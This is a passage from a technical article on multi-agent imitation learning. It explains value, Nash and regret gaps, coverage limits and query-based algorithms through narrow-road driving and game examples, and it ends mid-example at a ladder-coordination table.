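# Multi-agent imitation learning from suboptimal and heterogeneous demonstrations: what current methods can and cannot recover

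## What does it mean to learn joint behaviour from imperfect demonstrators?

Multi-agent imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which several interacting agents learn to act from records of how others acted together. The records may show cars on a motorway, two people carrying boxes, or programs playing a board game. They normally contain no scores, so the learner isn't told what the demonstrators wanted or how well they did. Much of the appeal is that nobody has to write down a numerical reward, which is hard for something like considerate driving. Song, Ren and colleagues (2018) point out in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that this gets harder with several agents, whose rewards may differ or even conflict.

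People in recordings make mistakes, differ in skill and have their own habits. Seo and Unhelkar (2022), in *Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning of Team Policies from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, describe three ways real teamwork departs from the assumptions of earlier methods. A team may not be in equilibrium, meaning that some member could do better by acting differently. It may perform below its best because its members have different plans in mind. Its members may also differ in ability.

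### A road with room for one car

Ana and Ben are driving towards each other on a country road that narrows to a single lane. The state at any moment is the position and speed of both cars. Both drivers act at the same time, each choosing to go on, wait or reverse. Their choices, and perhaps some chance factor such as a patch of ice, determine the next state. Each driver then receives a separate reward, such as the minutes saved minus a penalty for ending up nose to nose.

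This is a Markov game. Formally it consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A_i$ for each agent $i$, a probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after the joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, a reward function $r_i(s,a)$ for each agent, and a distribution of starting states. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Agent $i$'s value under a way of playing $\pi$ is the expected discounted total:

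$$V_i^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_i(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

A demonstration is a recording of one complete encounter. It includes the states and what both drivers did in each, but not the rewards. Some methods have only a fixed set of recordings, while others can also ask the demonstrators what they would do in a new situation. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate settings because a demonstrator who answers questions can give advice about states that no recording contains.

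The way of playing, $\pi$, is a joint policy, which gives the probability of every combination of actions in each state. Suppose a road worker, out of the camera's view, waves one car through at random. Half the time Ana goes and Ben waits, half the time the reverse, and they never both go. If each driver instead tosses a private coin, each still goes half the time, but both go in a quarter of encounters and both wait in another quarter. The private coins make a product policy, $\pi(a \mid s) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid s)$, and no product policy can reproduce the drivers' joint behaviour under the worker. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) builds its theory around a mediator like the worker, who privately recommends an action to each agent. If no agent gains by disobeying, the agents are in a correlated equilibrium.

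An occupancy measure records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. If $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the agents are in state $s$ and take joint action $a$ at step $t$, the measure is

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\big[\,p_0(s,a) + \gamma\, p_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 p_2(s,a) + \cdots\big]$$

If Ana and Ben never meet nose to nose, that state has an occupancy of zero, and the data don't show how they would get out of it.

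Equilibrium is easier to explain if we reduce the encounter to a single decision, go or wait. Each cell shows Ana's reward first and Ben's second, and the numbers are only illustrative.

| | Ben waits | Ben goes |
|---|---|---|
| Ana goes | 2, 1 | −4, −4 |
| Ana waits | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of individual policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. "Ana goes, Ben waits" is one, because Ana would drop from 2 to 0 by waiting and Ben from 1 to −4 by going. "Ben goes, Ana waits" is another. In a third, each driver goes with probability 2/7 and earns 2/7 on average, which is less than the 1 that the waiting driver earns in the other two. Two demonstrators can therefore be in equilibrium and still do badly.

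### Three families of method

Behaviour cloning treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. States are the inputs, recorded actions are the labels, and training picks the policy that makes those actions most probable. With several agents one can do this for each agent separately, as Viano and colleagues do:

$$\hat\pi_i = \arg\max_{\pi_i} \sum_{(s,\,a_i) \in D} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid s)$$

This requires no simulator and no guess about anyone's motives. Its known weakness is drift. A cloned Ana brakes slightly late, ends up in a position that no recording contains, predicts worse there, and drifts further. In the classical analysis, the resulting loss in performance could grow with the square of the number of steps. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that this was too pessimistic for some cases. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the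 same state, and the class of policies contains the demonstrator's own and applies one rule at every step, then cloning with the logarithmic loss above leads to a loss in performance that grows only linearly. Growth can still be quadratic when demonstrators act partly at random, as people who make occasional mistakes may do. These results cover a single agent, and they guarantee only that the clone is nearly as good as the demonstrator, who need not be any good.

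Adversarial methods match occupancy measures instead. They train a classifier, called the discriminator, to separate the demonstrators' state-action pairs from the learner's, while training a policy that is rewarded when the classifier mislabels its pairs as the demonstrators'. Once the classifier can do no better than guess, the learner visits the same states as the demonstrators and acts the same way in them. Drift lowers the reward during training, so the policy learns to avoid it. However, the learner has to practise in the environment or in a simulator of it. The original single-agent method is Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), published in 2016.

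Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function under which the recorded behaviour is optimal, then trains a policy on that reward. The reward can carry over to a road with a different layout, where a copied habit may be useless. But many reward functions fit the same behaviour. If every outcome earns zero, for example, every policy is optimal, so the method needs a further rule for choosing among rewards. It also assumes that the demonstrators were at least roughly pursuing their own reward, which is less likely to hold when they are imperfect. Ho and Ermon proved that inferring a suitably regularised reward and then optimising it amounts to matching occupancy measures, which links this family of methods closely to the adversarial one.

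Song and colleagues carried this machinery from one agent to many. Two things stood in the way. While the other agents are still learning, each agent faces an environment that keeps changing. And a game can have several equilibria, as the narrow road does, so even the right rewards may not single out one way of playing. Their theory gets past the second obstacle by assuming a unique solution. Their algorithm, multi-agent GAIL, gives each agent $i$ a discriminator $D_i$ and solves

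$$\min_{\pi} \max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_i \log D_i(s,a_i)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi^E}\Big[\sum_i \log\big(1 - D_i(s,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi^E$ is the demonstrators' policy and a high $D_i$ marks a pair as the learner's. Agents who share a reward can share a discriminator, and there is a variant for two agents with opposite interests.

In one of their games, a "speaker" who cannot move has to guide a "listener" to the right landmark out of three. The shared-discriminator version reached the demonstrators' level with 200 recordings, while cloning fell well short even with 400. In another test, which used demonstrations that Song and colleagues describe as suboptimal, simulated two-legged walkers carried a long plank together. The ten recordings came from flat ground and heavy weights, while the learners had to cope with bumps and lighter weights. Clones failed 39.8% of the time,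 against 26.2% for multi-agent GAIL. This is thin evidence about bad demonstrators, because the recorded walkers were good at the task and the learners faced different conditions. Multi-agent GAIL could also practise on the new ground, which cloning does not do.

### What is wrong with the demonstrators, and what only looks wrong

Some mistakes are random slips. Ben's foot comes off the brake one time in fifty, but given enough recordings, his usual action stands out. The standard model of such mistakes is Boltzmann rationality, which makes the probability of a whole course of action proportional to $\exp(\beta \cdot \text{return})$, so a large $\beta$ means few mistakes.

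When errors are systematic, more recordings only confirm them. Ben might, for example, misjudge distances and stop far too early every time. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a commuter who takes route A four days running although route B is shorter. Boltzmann rationality still predicts B on day five, because in that model past choices carry no information about future ones once the situation is fixed. They instead apply the exponential to whole policies, $p(\pi) \propto \exp(\beta J(\pi))$, where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return, so that four days of A make a fifth likely. In the cooking game Overcooked, this predicted real players far better than Boltzmann rationality and about as well as cloning on much more data, but it requires a known reward function.

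Teammates can differ in skill. Ana has driven this road for twenty years and Ben passed his test last week, so Ana pulls in early because she knows Ben cannot reverse. This works well with Ben, but a learner that copies Ana will also pull in early for competent drivers, which wastes time. A team can also fail because its members follow different plans, even when either plan would work if both followed it. In an example from Seo and Unhelkar (2022), Alice and Rob must move boxes that are too heavy for either to move alone, but they head for different boxes.

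Skill can also be unequal between teams: some pairs of drivers pass each other smoothly and others dither. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, write down a single-agent version of this. Each demonstrator $i$ has an unknown expertise $\alpha_i$, and the data from that demonstrator are a mixture,

$$\rho_i = \alpha_i\, \rho^{\text{optimal}} + (1-\alpha_i)\, \rho^{\text{suboptimal}}$$

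so that everyone draws on the same good behaviour and the same bad behaviour, in different proportions. It is a tidy model, but somebody who is equally good in a different way has no natural place in it.

Demonstrators may follow different conventions that each work. A British driver who flashes the headlights often means "after you", whereas at crossroads in the Philippines the first driver to flash goes first. Either convention gets both cars through, but if a driver from one country meets a driver from the other, both could go at once. *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2025) distinguishes such differences from bad teamwork, using the example of a team serving two conveyor belts. The team can divide the belts between its members in several near-optimal ways, but it is bad teamwork for two members to crowd round one belt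 while the other stands unattended. Recordings of real teams contain both kinds of variation, yet most multi-agent methods assume that all the recordings come from a single team policy.

Last, demonstrators may want different things. Ana is late for work, while Ben has a sleeping child in the back and would rather arrive a minute later than brake hard. Each can be driving optimally for their own goals. *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues, 2026) studies single-agent demonstrators like these, all of them Pareto optimal, meaning that no policy does better than theirs on one objective without doing worse on another. It proves that cloning the pooled data can produce a policy that some other policy beats on every objective, however much data there is.

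Demonstrations can be heterogeneous without being suboptimal, since demonstrators with different conventions or goals can all be excellent. Demonstrators can also all behave the same way and do badly, as in a village where both drivers always stop and wait for the other. The difference affects which method to use. Removing poor recordings still leaves two good conventions mixed together, and a bad habit that everyone shares will remain after recordings are sorted by convention. Without rewards, it may be hard to tell which problem the data have, because two clusters of behaviour could be two customs or a skilled group and a clumsy one.

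### Five things a learner might recover

The most modest goal is to reproduce the demonstrators' behaviour, with the same actions occurring at the same frequencies in the same situations. For some uses, the mistakes should be reproduced too. A traffic simulator, for example, is worse if it leaves out drivers who stop too early. The usual measure is the average difference between learned and demonstrated action probabilities over the states that the demonstrators visit.

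A second target is the payoff. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, define the value gap as the most that any agent loses when everybody follows the learned policy $\pi$ instead of the demonstrators' policy $\pi^E$:

$$\text{ValueGap}(\pi) = \max_i \left( V_i^{\pi^E} - V_i^{\pi} \right)$$

Close copying limits this loss, but the bound can be loose. For $n$ agents with rewards between −1 and 1 and a cloning error of $\epsilon$, the value gap is at most $n\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. With two agents, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 200, which is also the largest gap any policy could have. In this case, the bound is informative only when the error is below 0.01.

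Stability is a different matter, because the value gap supposes that everybody follows the learned policy. Drivers may not. The Nash gap, or exploitability, is the most that any one agent could gain by departing from the learned policy while the others ($\pi_{-i}$) stick to it:

$$\text{NashGap}(\pi) = \max_i \left( \max_{\pi_i'} V_i^{\pi_i',\, \pi_{-i}} - V_i^{\pi} \right)$$

In the recordings of the earlier one-decision game, Ana always goes and Ben always waits, for values of 2 and 1. The learner copies Ana exactly, but its Ben goes by mistake one time in ten. Ana now earns $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times (-4) = 1.4$ and Ben earns $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-4) = 0.5$. Ana loses 0.6 and Ben loses 0.5, so the value gap is the larger loss, 0.6. The Nash gap depends on what each driver could gain by changing behaviour alone. Ana could gain nothing, since waiting would earn her only 0.1. Ben could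 earn 1 by always waiting, a gain of 0.5, so the Nash gap is 0.5. The value gap therefore comes from Ana, who loses more from Ben's error, and the Nash gap comes from Ben, who is the only one able to gain by changing.

When the demonstrators are flawed, a learner can have no value gap but a large Nash gap. Suppose the recordings come from the village where both drivers always wait. A perfect copy has a value gap of 0 and a Nash gap of 2, because either driver would gain 2 by going. Tang and colleagues prove that a policy with a value gap of 0 can leave a large incentive to deviate even when the demonstrators are in equilibrium. They use a third measure, the regret gap, which subtracts the demonstrators' own incentive to deviate from the learner's. In the village it is 0, which counts as success if the goal was a policy as stable as the demonstrators', but not if the policy itself had to be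 stable.

The goals behind the behaviour are a fourth target, and the recordings may be far from enough to identify them. Ana always goes and Ben always waits, but this could be because Ana is in a hurry, because Ben is polite, or because a local rule favours traffic from Ana's side. These explanations lead to different predictions once the road is widened or Ben sells the car.

The most ambitious target is to do better than the demonstrators. In the village, a learner that sent Ana through while Ben waited would have a value gap of −1, meaning that even the driver who gained least would be better off by 1. Copying alone gives no reason to expect this, so the learner needs other information about what counts as better. Zhang, Mattson and Brown (2026), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the team a known reward to practise on after it has learned from demonstrations.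 Their teams beat the demonstrator on two of four simulated tasks. Pan and colleagues do without the reward and rely on differences between demonstrators, which works only if the demonstrators differ and those differences reflect skill.

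## What can be recovered when the demonstrators are already at equilibrium?

Suppose that Ana and Ben are in equilibrium and that a learner copies everything in years of recordings of them. This case is a useful benchmark because data from imperfect drivers can hardly do better. The learner recovers the payoff, but it is less certain to recover stability, which depends on what would happen in situations that Ana and Ben never get into.

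In the recordings, Ana always goes and Ben always waits, which earns him 1. If Ben barged in, Ana would not give way and he would get −4, so he never tries it, and no recording shows what Ana does when the cars are nose to nose. The learner has to choose an action for her there. If the learned Ana gives way, Ben earns 2 by barging in, 1 more than by waiting, even though the copy matches the demonstrators perfectly in every recorded situation.

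### What makes deviating pay

Tang and colleagues break such a gain into parts. Let $V_i(\pi)$ be agent $i$'s value when everyone follows the joint policy $\pi$, and let $V_i(\pi,\phi)$ be its value when agent $i$ departs from $\pi$ by some rule $\phi$ while the others keep following it. Then

$$V_i(\pi,\phi)-V_i(\pi)=\underbrace{V_i(\pi,\phi)-V_i(\pi^E,\phi)}_{\text{difference in response}}+\underbrace{V_i(\pi^E,\phi)-V_i(\pi^E)}_{\text{demonstrator's own gain}}+\underbrace{V_i(\pi^E)-V_i(\pi)}_{\text{value difference}}$$

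When Ben barges in, the learned Ana reacts so differently from the real one that the difference in response is 2 − (−4) = 6. The demonstrator's gain is −4 − 1 = −5, which is why the real Ben never tried it. The value difference is 0, so Ben's total gain is 6 − 5 + 0 = 1. The policy's regret is the largest such gain over all agents and deviations. If the agents act independently, regret equals the Nash gap.

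Ordinary imitation reduces the value difference. The difference in response is harder to reduce because it depends on what the other agents would do after a deviation, which demonstrations without deviations don't show.

Tang and colleagues prove how large the regret gap can be with a game of $H$ steps in which two agents share every reward. The demonstrators both play action 1 at the start and follow a path on which nobody earns anything. If agent 1 plays action 2 instead, the pair reaches a junction, where agent 1 can open a path worth 1 per step, provided that agent 2 plays action 1 there. Demonstrator 2 would play action 3, which keeps the path shut, so the demonstrators are in equilibrium. A learned pair whose agent 2 would play action 1 at the junction can match the demonstrators' occupancy measure exactly, because neither pair reaches the junction, yet its agent 1 can gain $H-2$ by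 deviating. With 100 steps the regret gap is 98, and recording more demonstrations does not reduce it.

Unusually, the deviation in this game makes both agents better off. A large regret gap means that at least one agent would gain by deviating from the policy. The deviation need not hurt the others, though it does in games where one side's gain is the other's loss.

None of this arises with a single agent, because nobody else is there to respond. Tang and colleagues show that the regret gap and the value gap are then equal. With several agents, closing the regret gap under every reward function also closes the value gap, but closing it under the true rewards alone does not. For example, if a learner swapped the roles on the narrow road so that Ben went and Ana waited, it would have no regret, but Ana's payoff would still drop from 2 to 1.

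### Coverage or questions

A learner can find out how demonstrators respond to deviations either from recordings that already contain the relevant states or by asking the demonstrators. Tang and colleagues analyse both methods, assuming that one wrong action by anyone changes an agent's expected total reward by at most $u$. This assumption rules out crashes from which even the demonstrators couldn't recover.

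The first approach assumes that the demonstrators spend at least a fraction $\beta$ of their time in every state. Cloning with an average error of $\epsilon$ then has a regret gap of order $\epsilon u H/\beta$. This guarantee is weak because $1/\beta$ can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same bound, which is tight. This differs from the single-agent case, where practice in the environment corrects drift. Practice shows a learner where a deviation leads, but not what the demonstrators would have done there.

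Their algorithm MALICE removes the factor $1/\beta$ by reweighting the cloning error. It minimises

$$\max_{i,\,\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \pi^E}\left[\frac{d^{\pi,\phi}(s)}{d^{\pi^E}(s)}\;\ell\big(\pi^E(s),\pi(s)\big)\right]$$

where $d(s)$ is the share of time spent in state $s$ and $\ell$ measures how far the learner's action probabilities are from the demonstrators'. A mistake at the nose-to-nose state counts heavily if a deviating Ben would often go there, even if the recordings rarely do. The regret gap falls to order $\epsilon u H$. Part of this improvement is bookkeeping, though: $\epsilon$ now stands for the reweighted error, which takes more data to push down wherever recordings are rare.

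BLADES, the second algorithm, needs no coverage. It tries out each deviation, asks the demonstrators what they would do in the states it leads to, and retrains on all the answers, which again gives order $\epsilon u H$. Both algorithms loop over every possible deviation, and even a single agent with ten states and three actions has about 200 trillion deterministic ones. Tang and colleagues left practical versions to later work and ran no experiments.

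### How many recordings it takes

These bounds start from a given imitation error and leave open how much data it takes to reach it. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, supplied the first counts. They work mainly with two-player zero-sum games, in which one player wins what the other loses, and they add up both players' possible gains where the Nash gap defined earlier takes the larger. If $N$ recordings come from a Nash equilibrium, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ cloning achieves

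$$\text{Nash gap} \;\le\; C\cdot\frac{8}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{|S|\,|A|\,\log^2(2|S|/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A|$ the larger of the two players' numbers of actions.

The factor $C$ is the concentrability coefficient. It is based on the ratio between how often a deviating player would visit a state and how often the demonstrators visit it. The deviating player uses a best response to the learned opponent, but its visits are counted in play against the real demonstrator. $C$ is the sum of the two players' largest ratios over all states. If a deviating player would spend half the time in a state that makes up 1% of the recordings, the ratio there is 50. The error shrinks with the square root of $N$, so a $C$ that is 50 times larger requires 2,500 times as many recordings for the same bound. If the deviating player can reach a state that no recording contains,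 $C$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

A better method would not help in that last case. Freihaut and colleagues construct a family of zero-sum games in which any departure from the demonstrated opening leads to one unrecorded state. There each player has a single safe action, and every other action lets the opponent win 1 per step from then on. The demonstrators would play safe there, so departing against them doesn't change a player's payoff. The safe action varies across the family but the recordings are identical, so the learner has to guess. Its Nash gap is at least $1/(1-\gamma)$ in some game of the family, however much data it has. Even knowing every transition in the game doesn't help, because every pair of actions leads to a different new state and nothing identifies the safe actions. In the game of Tang and colleagues, a learner that knew the transitions could at least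 steer back to the demonstrators' path.

### A game with three states

*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) uses a three-state zero-sum game to show that it is not enough to cover the states a deviator would visit by playing a best response to the demonstrators.

At the start, player 2 alone decides where to go next. One choice leads to an idle state in which nobody wins anything. The other leads to a betting state, where the players repeat a slightly lopsided version of matching pennies. The cells show what player 1 wins from player 2 each time, with the size of the lopsidedness chosen here for illustration:

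| | Player 2 shows heads | Player 2 shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 shows heads | 1.4 | −1 |
| Player 1 shows tails | −1 | 1 |

In the betting state, player 1 shows heads with probability 5/11 at equilibrium. This earns $1.4 \times 5/11 - 6/11 = 1/11$ against heads and $-5/11 + 6/11 = 1/11$ against tails, so player 2 loses 1/11 per round on average, whichever side it plays.

At the start, player 2 always picks the idle state at equilibrium, because it loses nothing there and 1/11 per round in the betting state. The recordings therefore contain no betting. They still cover every state that a best response to these demonstrators would visit, since betting against the real player 1 is a losing move.

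The learned player 1 has no data on the betting state, so it might always show heads there. Player 2 can then bet, show tails every time and win 1 per round. Betting is profitable against the copy, although it would have been foolish against the demonstrator. A learner that guessed 50:50 would happen to be safe with these payoffs, but with other payoffs it would lose too, and the recordings contain no payoffs.

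The relevant coefficient is therefore the larger $C_{\max}$, the worst ratio over best responses to any policy the learner might end up with. Freihaut and colleagues prove that for every method that works only from recordings, there is a game with finite $C$ and infinite $C_{\max}$ in which the Nash gap is at least $(H-1)/60$. When $C_{\max}$ is finite, any such method needs at least on the order of $C_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ recordings to bring the Nash gap down to $\varepsilon$. The proof uses two versions of the betting state whose lopsidedness differs by about $\varepsilon$. Telling them apart takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ observations of that state, and only one recording in $C_{\max}$ contains one.

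Cloning needs on the order of $C_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples, times factors for the size of the game. This matches the lower bound's dependence on $\varepsilon$ but is larger by a factor of $C_{\max}$. So when cloning produces an exploitable policy from equilibrium data, a better offline algorithm is unlikely to fix the problem in general, because the recordings don't contain the necessary information.

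### Asking the demonstrators

If a learner can query the demonstrators, its guarantee no longer depends on the coefficient, and the two papers by Freihaut and colleagues show how quickly the number of queries needed fell. Their first algorithm, MAIL-BRO, assumes a subroutine that computes a best response to any policy, and needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-4}$ queries. MURMAIL replaces the subroutine with an opponent trained to seek out the states where learner and demonstrator disagree most, and queries the demonstrator there. It needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-8}$ queries because it has to train a new opponent after every update.

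MAIL-WARM, from the later paper, explores first and imitates afterwards. One player follows the demonstrator's policy while the other practises reaching each state at each time step, ignoring the game's real rewards. The algorithm then collects the demonstrator's actions along these routes and clones them, and repeats the process with the roles reversed. Since the exploration doesn't depend on what has been learned, it happens only once, and the number of questions drops to the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$. Halving the target gap multiplies the number of questions by 4, compared with 256 under MURMAIL's bound. No algorithm can improve on the exponent, because the betting game alone requires on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ questions.

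The guarantee for MAIL-WARM still grows with $H^7 |S|^3 |A|^3$. For a game with 72 states and 4 actions, the state and action terms alone contribute a factor of about 24 million.

The theory also assumes that demonstrators have a fixed policy for every state, including states they never visit. A computer program has one, but Ana, who has never been nose to nose with anybody, may have no settled habit to report when asked, and what she says she would do may differ from what she would do.

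### What the experiments showed

The experiments, run on small games with computed demonstrators, agree with the theory. In the three-state game, Freihaut and colleagues varied how often the betting state appeared in the data. Cloning got worse as the state became rarer and failed when it was absent, although $C$ stayed the same. In the earlier paper's hard game, MURMAIL reduced the Nash gap where cloning could not, but cloning could be more efficient when the data covered the otherwise unrecorded state.

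Another experiment used a 3-by-3 grid on which two agents race for a corner. The winner gets 1 and the loser −1, and the 72 states are the possible positions of the two agents. The demonstrators played an equilibrium computed by a solver. The clone's Nash gap levelled off as the data grew. When the data came from a mixture of several equilibria, which covers more of the grid, the gap levelled off at a smaller value. MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM kept improving with both kinds of data, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer questions.

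The analysis so far treats each state as unrelated to every other, although somebody who has seen Ana hold her ground on one narrow road has some idea of what she'd do on the next. Viano and colleagues bring this into the theory with linear Markov games, where $d$ numerical features describe each state and action. When the other agents follow the demonstrators, an agent's expected rewards and the probabilities of the next state must be linear in these features. The coefficient then depends on whether the data contain states with features similar to those of the states a deviator would reach, rather than those exact states. It is never larger than $C_{\max}$ and can be finite when $C_{\max}$ is infinite.

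Giving every state the same features would make coverage perfect, but the features would be useless for describing the game, so good features have to balance the two. On the racing grid, cloning failed with one feature per state-action pair and with 80 hand-made features based on the agents' relative positions, although both fitted the training data perfectly. With features from a neural network, the Nash gap went to zero from the same kind of recordings. Nobody can yet predict which features will do this, and Viano and colleagues list estimating the coefficient as an open problem.

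The interactive algorithm avoids the coefficient and needs on the order of $H^7 d^4/\varepsilon^2$ questions, which doesn't grow with the number of states. It closed the gap on the grid with both feature sets on which cloning had failed. A neural-network version also closed the gap in noughts and crosses, where deep cloning failed.

The harder test was Connect Four, in which the first player can force a win. A perfect solver answered the interactive learner's questions. Playing first, the interactive learner won 21% of games against an approximate best response, and the clone won none. Against opponents that played the solver's moves with increasing noise, the interactive learner's win rate rose from 32% to 97% and the clone's from 0% to 54%. The interactive learner did much better than the clone, but it still lacked most of the demonstrator's skill against a strong opponent, since a perfect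 copy of the solver would have won every game.

### When a small error is enough

A team that has trained a clone can measure its imitation error. Bergerault and colleagues examine when the team can also use that error to draw conclusions about stability.

Imitation recovers the demonstrators' equilibrium in one ideal case. If the demonstrators are at a Nash equilibrium and visit every state, and the learner matches exactly how often they take each action in each state, then the learner's policy is the same as theirs and its Nash gap is zero. Full coverage and exact matching are both necessary. Without full coverage, the learner's Nash gap in a version of the junction game is proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the effective length of the game.

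Matching only the demonstrators' states fails even with full coverage. A learner might do this when it has video that shows positions but not controls. In their example, two agents cycle through three states. The demonstrators always choose the same action as each other and earn 2/3 per step on average. A learner whose agents always choose different actions visits each state as often as the demonstrators do, but earns −1 per step. Its Nash gap is at least $(5/3)/(1-\gamma)$, which at $\gamma = 0.9$ is about 16.7 out of a possible 20.

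In practice, the learner never matches the demonstrators exactly. Full state coverage then no longer guarantees that it recovers an equilibrium, because a mistake in a state at the end of a long chain hardly affects the average cloning error. Bergerault and colleagues build a game in which the learner errs only in such a state. The average error can be arbitrarily small, yet the best response to the learner is completely different from the demonstrator's policy.

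They also prove that it is PPAD-hard to compute the smallest Nash gap that a policy with a given imitation error might have in a given game, even when the game is one-shot with two players and every payoff is known. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one, and computing a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest of these problems. The result doesn't rule out looser bounds, or exact answers for special kinds of game.

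One special kind is a game in which every demonstrator has a dominant strategy, a policy that is best whatever the others do. For $n$ agents with a cloning error of $\epsilon$, the Nash gap is then at most

$$\frac{2n\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

which is twice the general bound on the value gap. With two agents and an error of 0.01, this gives 4 at $\gamma = 0.9$, out of a possible 20. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it gives 400, twice the largest possible gap, so it guarantees nothing.

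Dominant strategies are also rare wherever coordination matters. On the narrow road, Ana's best choice depends on Ben's. For such games, Bergerault and colleagues add a term $\delta(\epsilon)$ to the bound's numerator. This term, which lies between 0 and 2, measures how far an agent's best response can move when the others' behaviour changes by $\epsilon$. In the one-decision version of the road, going remains Ana's best response as long as Ben goes less than 2/7 of the time, so a slightly inaccurate copy of "Ana goes, Ben waits" doesn't change it. In the equilibrium where both drivers randomise, the slightest change in Ben's behaviour makes either always going or always waiting her only best response. The bound tolerates only small shifts in best response. At $\gamma = 0.9$, with two agents and an error of 0.01, it guarantees nothing once $\delta$ reaches 0.16.

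### When the demonstrators are not quite at equilibrium

Real demonstrators are seldom exactly at equilibrium. If a learner copies them perfectly in every state, visited or not, the difference in response and the value difference in the decomposition are both zero for every deviation. Only the demonstrator's own gain is left, so the copy has exactly the demonstrators' regret. This is why a perfect copy of the drivers in the village where both always wait had a Nash gap of 2.

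Several of the guarantees above assume that the data come from an exact Nash equilibrium. These are the guarantees in both papers by Freihaut and colleagues, in Bergerault and colleagues, and in Viano and colleagues, who also require that their features can closely approximate the equilibrium policy. Tang and colleagues do not need the equilibrium assumption. They bound only the regret gap, and they prove that if the demonstrators' regret is at most $\delta_1$ and the regret gap is at most $\delta_2$, the learner's regret is at most $\delta_1 + \delta_2$.

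The cloning bound in *Learning Equilibria from Data* extends in the same way. Write $V$ for player 1's value, $\mu$ for player 1's policies and $\nu$ for player 2's, with a hat for the copies. Let $\mu^*$ and $\nu^*$ be the best responses to the copied opponents. The Nash gap of the copy is then

$$\underbrace{V^{\mu^*,\hat\nu}-V^{\mu^*,\nu^E}}_{\text{error in copying player 2}}+\underbrace{V^{\mu^*,\nu^E}-V^{\mu^E,\nu^*}}_{\text{at most the demonstrators' Nash gap}}+\underbrace{V^{\mu^E,\nu^*}-V^{\hat\mu,\nu^*}}_{\text{error in copying player 1}}$$

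If the demonstrators are at an exact equilibrium, the middle part is never positive, so the published proof drops it. Otherwise it must be kept, which adds the demonstrators' Nash gap to the bound. The rest of the proof doesn't use the equilibrium assumption. MAIL-WARM's exploration doesn't seem to rely on it either, so its bound should grow by the same amount.

More data reduces the two copying errors but not the middle term, which comes from the demonstrators' own flaws. Querying the demonstrators doesn't reduce it either, because they answer with the same flawed behavior, which the learner then copies in more states. Flawed demonstrators do visit states that equilibrium play never reaches, which improves coverage, but with cloning, the extra coverage only helps the learner reproduce their flaws more accurately.

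The learner also cannot determine from the recordings how much regret it has inherited. In a second village, both drivers might always wait because the road ahead is flooded. Neither would gain anything by going, so waiting is an equilibrium there. If the water is out of the camera's view, the recordings from the two villages are identical.

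## What goes wrong when teams with different habits are pooled?

So far we have assumed that all the demonstrators follow a single joint policy, good or bad. Most real datasets pool recordings from many teams, and a learner trained on them can behave badly even if every team is excellent.

If Ana goes and Ben waits in half the recordings of the narrow road, and they swap roles in the other half, each driver earns 1.5 on average. Clones trained separately each choose to go or wait with equal probability, independently of each other, like the drivers with private coins. Each clone therefore earns $(2-4+0+1)/4=-0.25$ on average, so the value gap is 1.75. The Nash gap is 0.75, because a driver who always waited would earn 0.5 on average with the same partner.

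Pooling can hurt when agents have to coordinate, because an average of two good strategies can be worse than either. In the racing-grid experiment, cloning did better on a mixture of several equilibria because the race is a two-player zero-sum game. In such a game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player the value of the game against any opponent, and so does an average of several equilibrium strategies, so pooling them improves coverage and does no harm.

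### Two worked examples

A team of $n$ agents meets an obstacle. Half the recorded teams all went left and half all went right, and both work. Each separately cloned agent goes left with probability 1/2, so the probability that they all agree is

$$2\cdot\left(\tfrac12\right)^n = 2^{1-n}$$

which is 50% for two agents, 12.5% for four and about 0.2% for ten. More recordings only make the estimate of 1/2 more precise. Qiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Score Decomposition*, prove the same result as a distance: the clones' joint behaviour differs from the data by $1-2^{1-n}$, the share of the time in which they do something no team did. With $K$ equally common conventions the chance of agreement is $K^{1-n}$, or under 4% for three conventions and four agents.

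There is an easy fix for this example, which is to have each agent take its most common action instead of sampling. If 51% of the recorded teams went left, every clone goes left. Unfortunately, the fix doesn't work in general. Take two workers with one ladder:

| First worker | Second worker | Share of recordings |
|---|---|---|
| A (holds the ladder) | Y (climbs and paints) | 30% |
| A (holds the ladder) | Z (climbs and drills) | 25% |
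| B (climbs and paints) | X (holds the ladder) | 25% |
| C (climbs and drills) | X (holds the ladder) | 20% |

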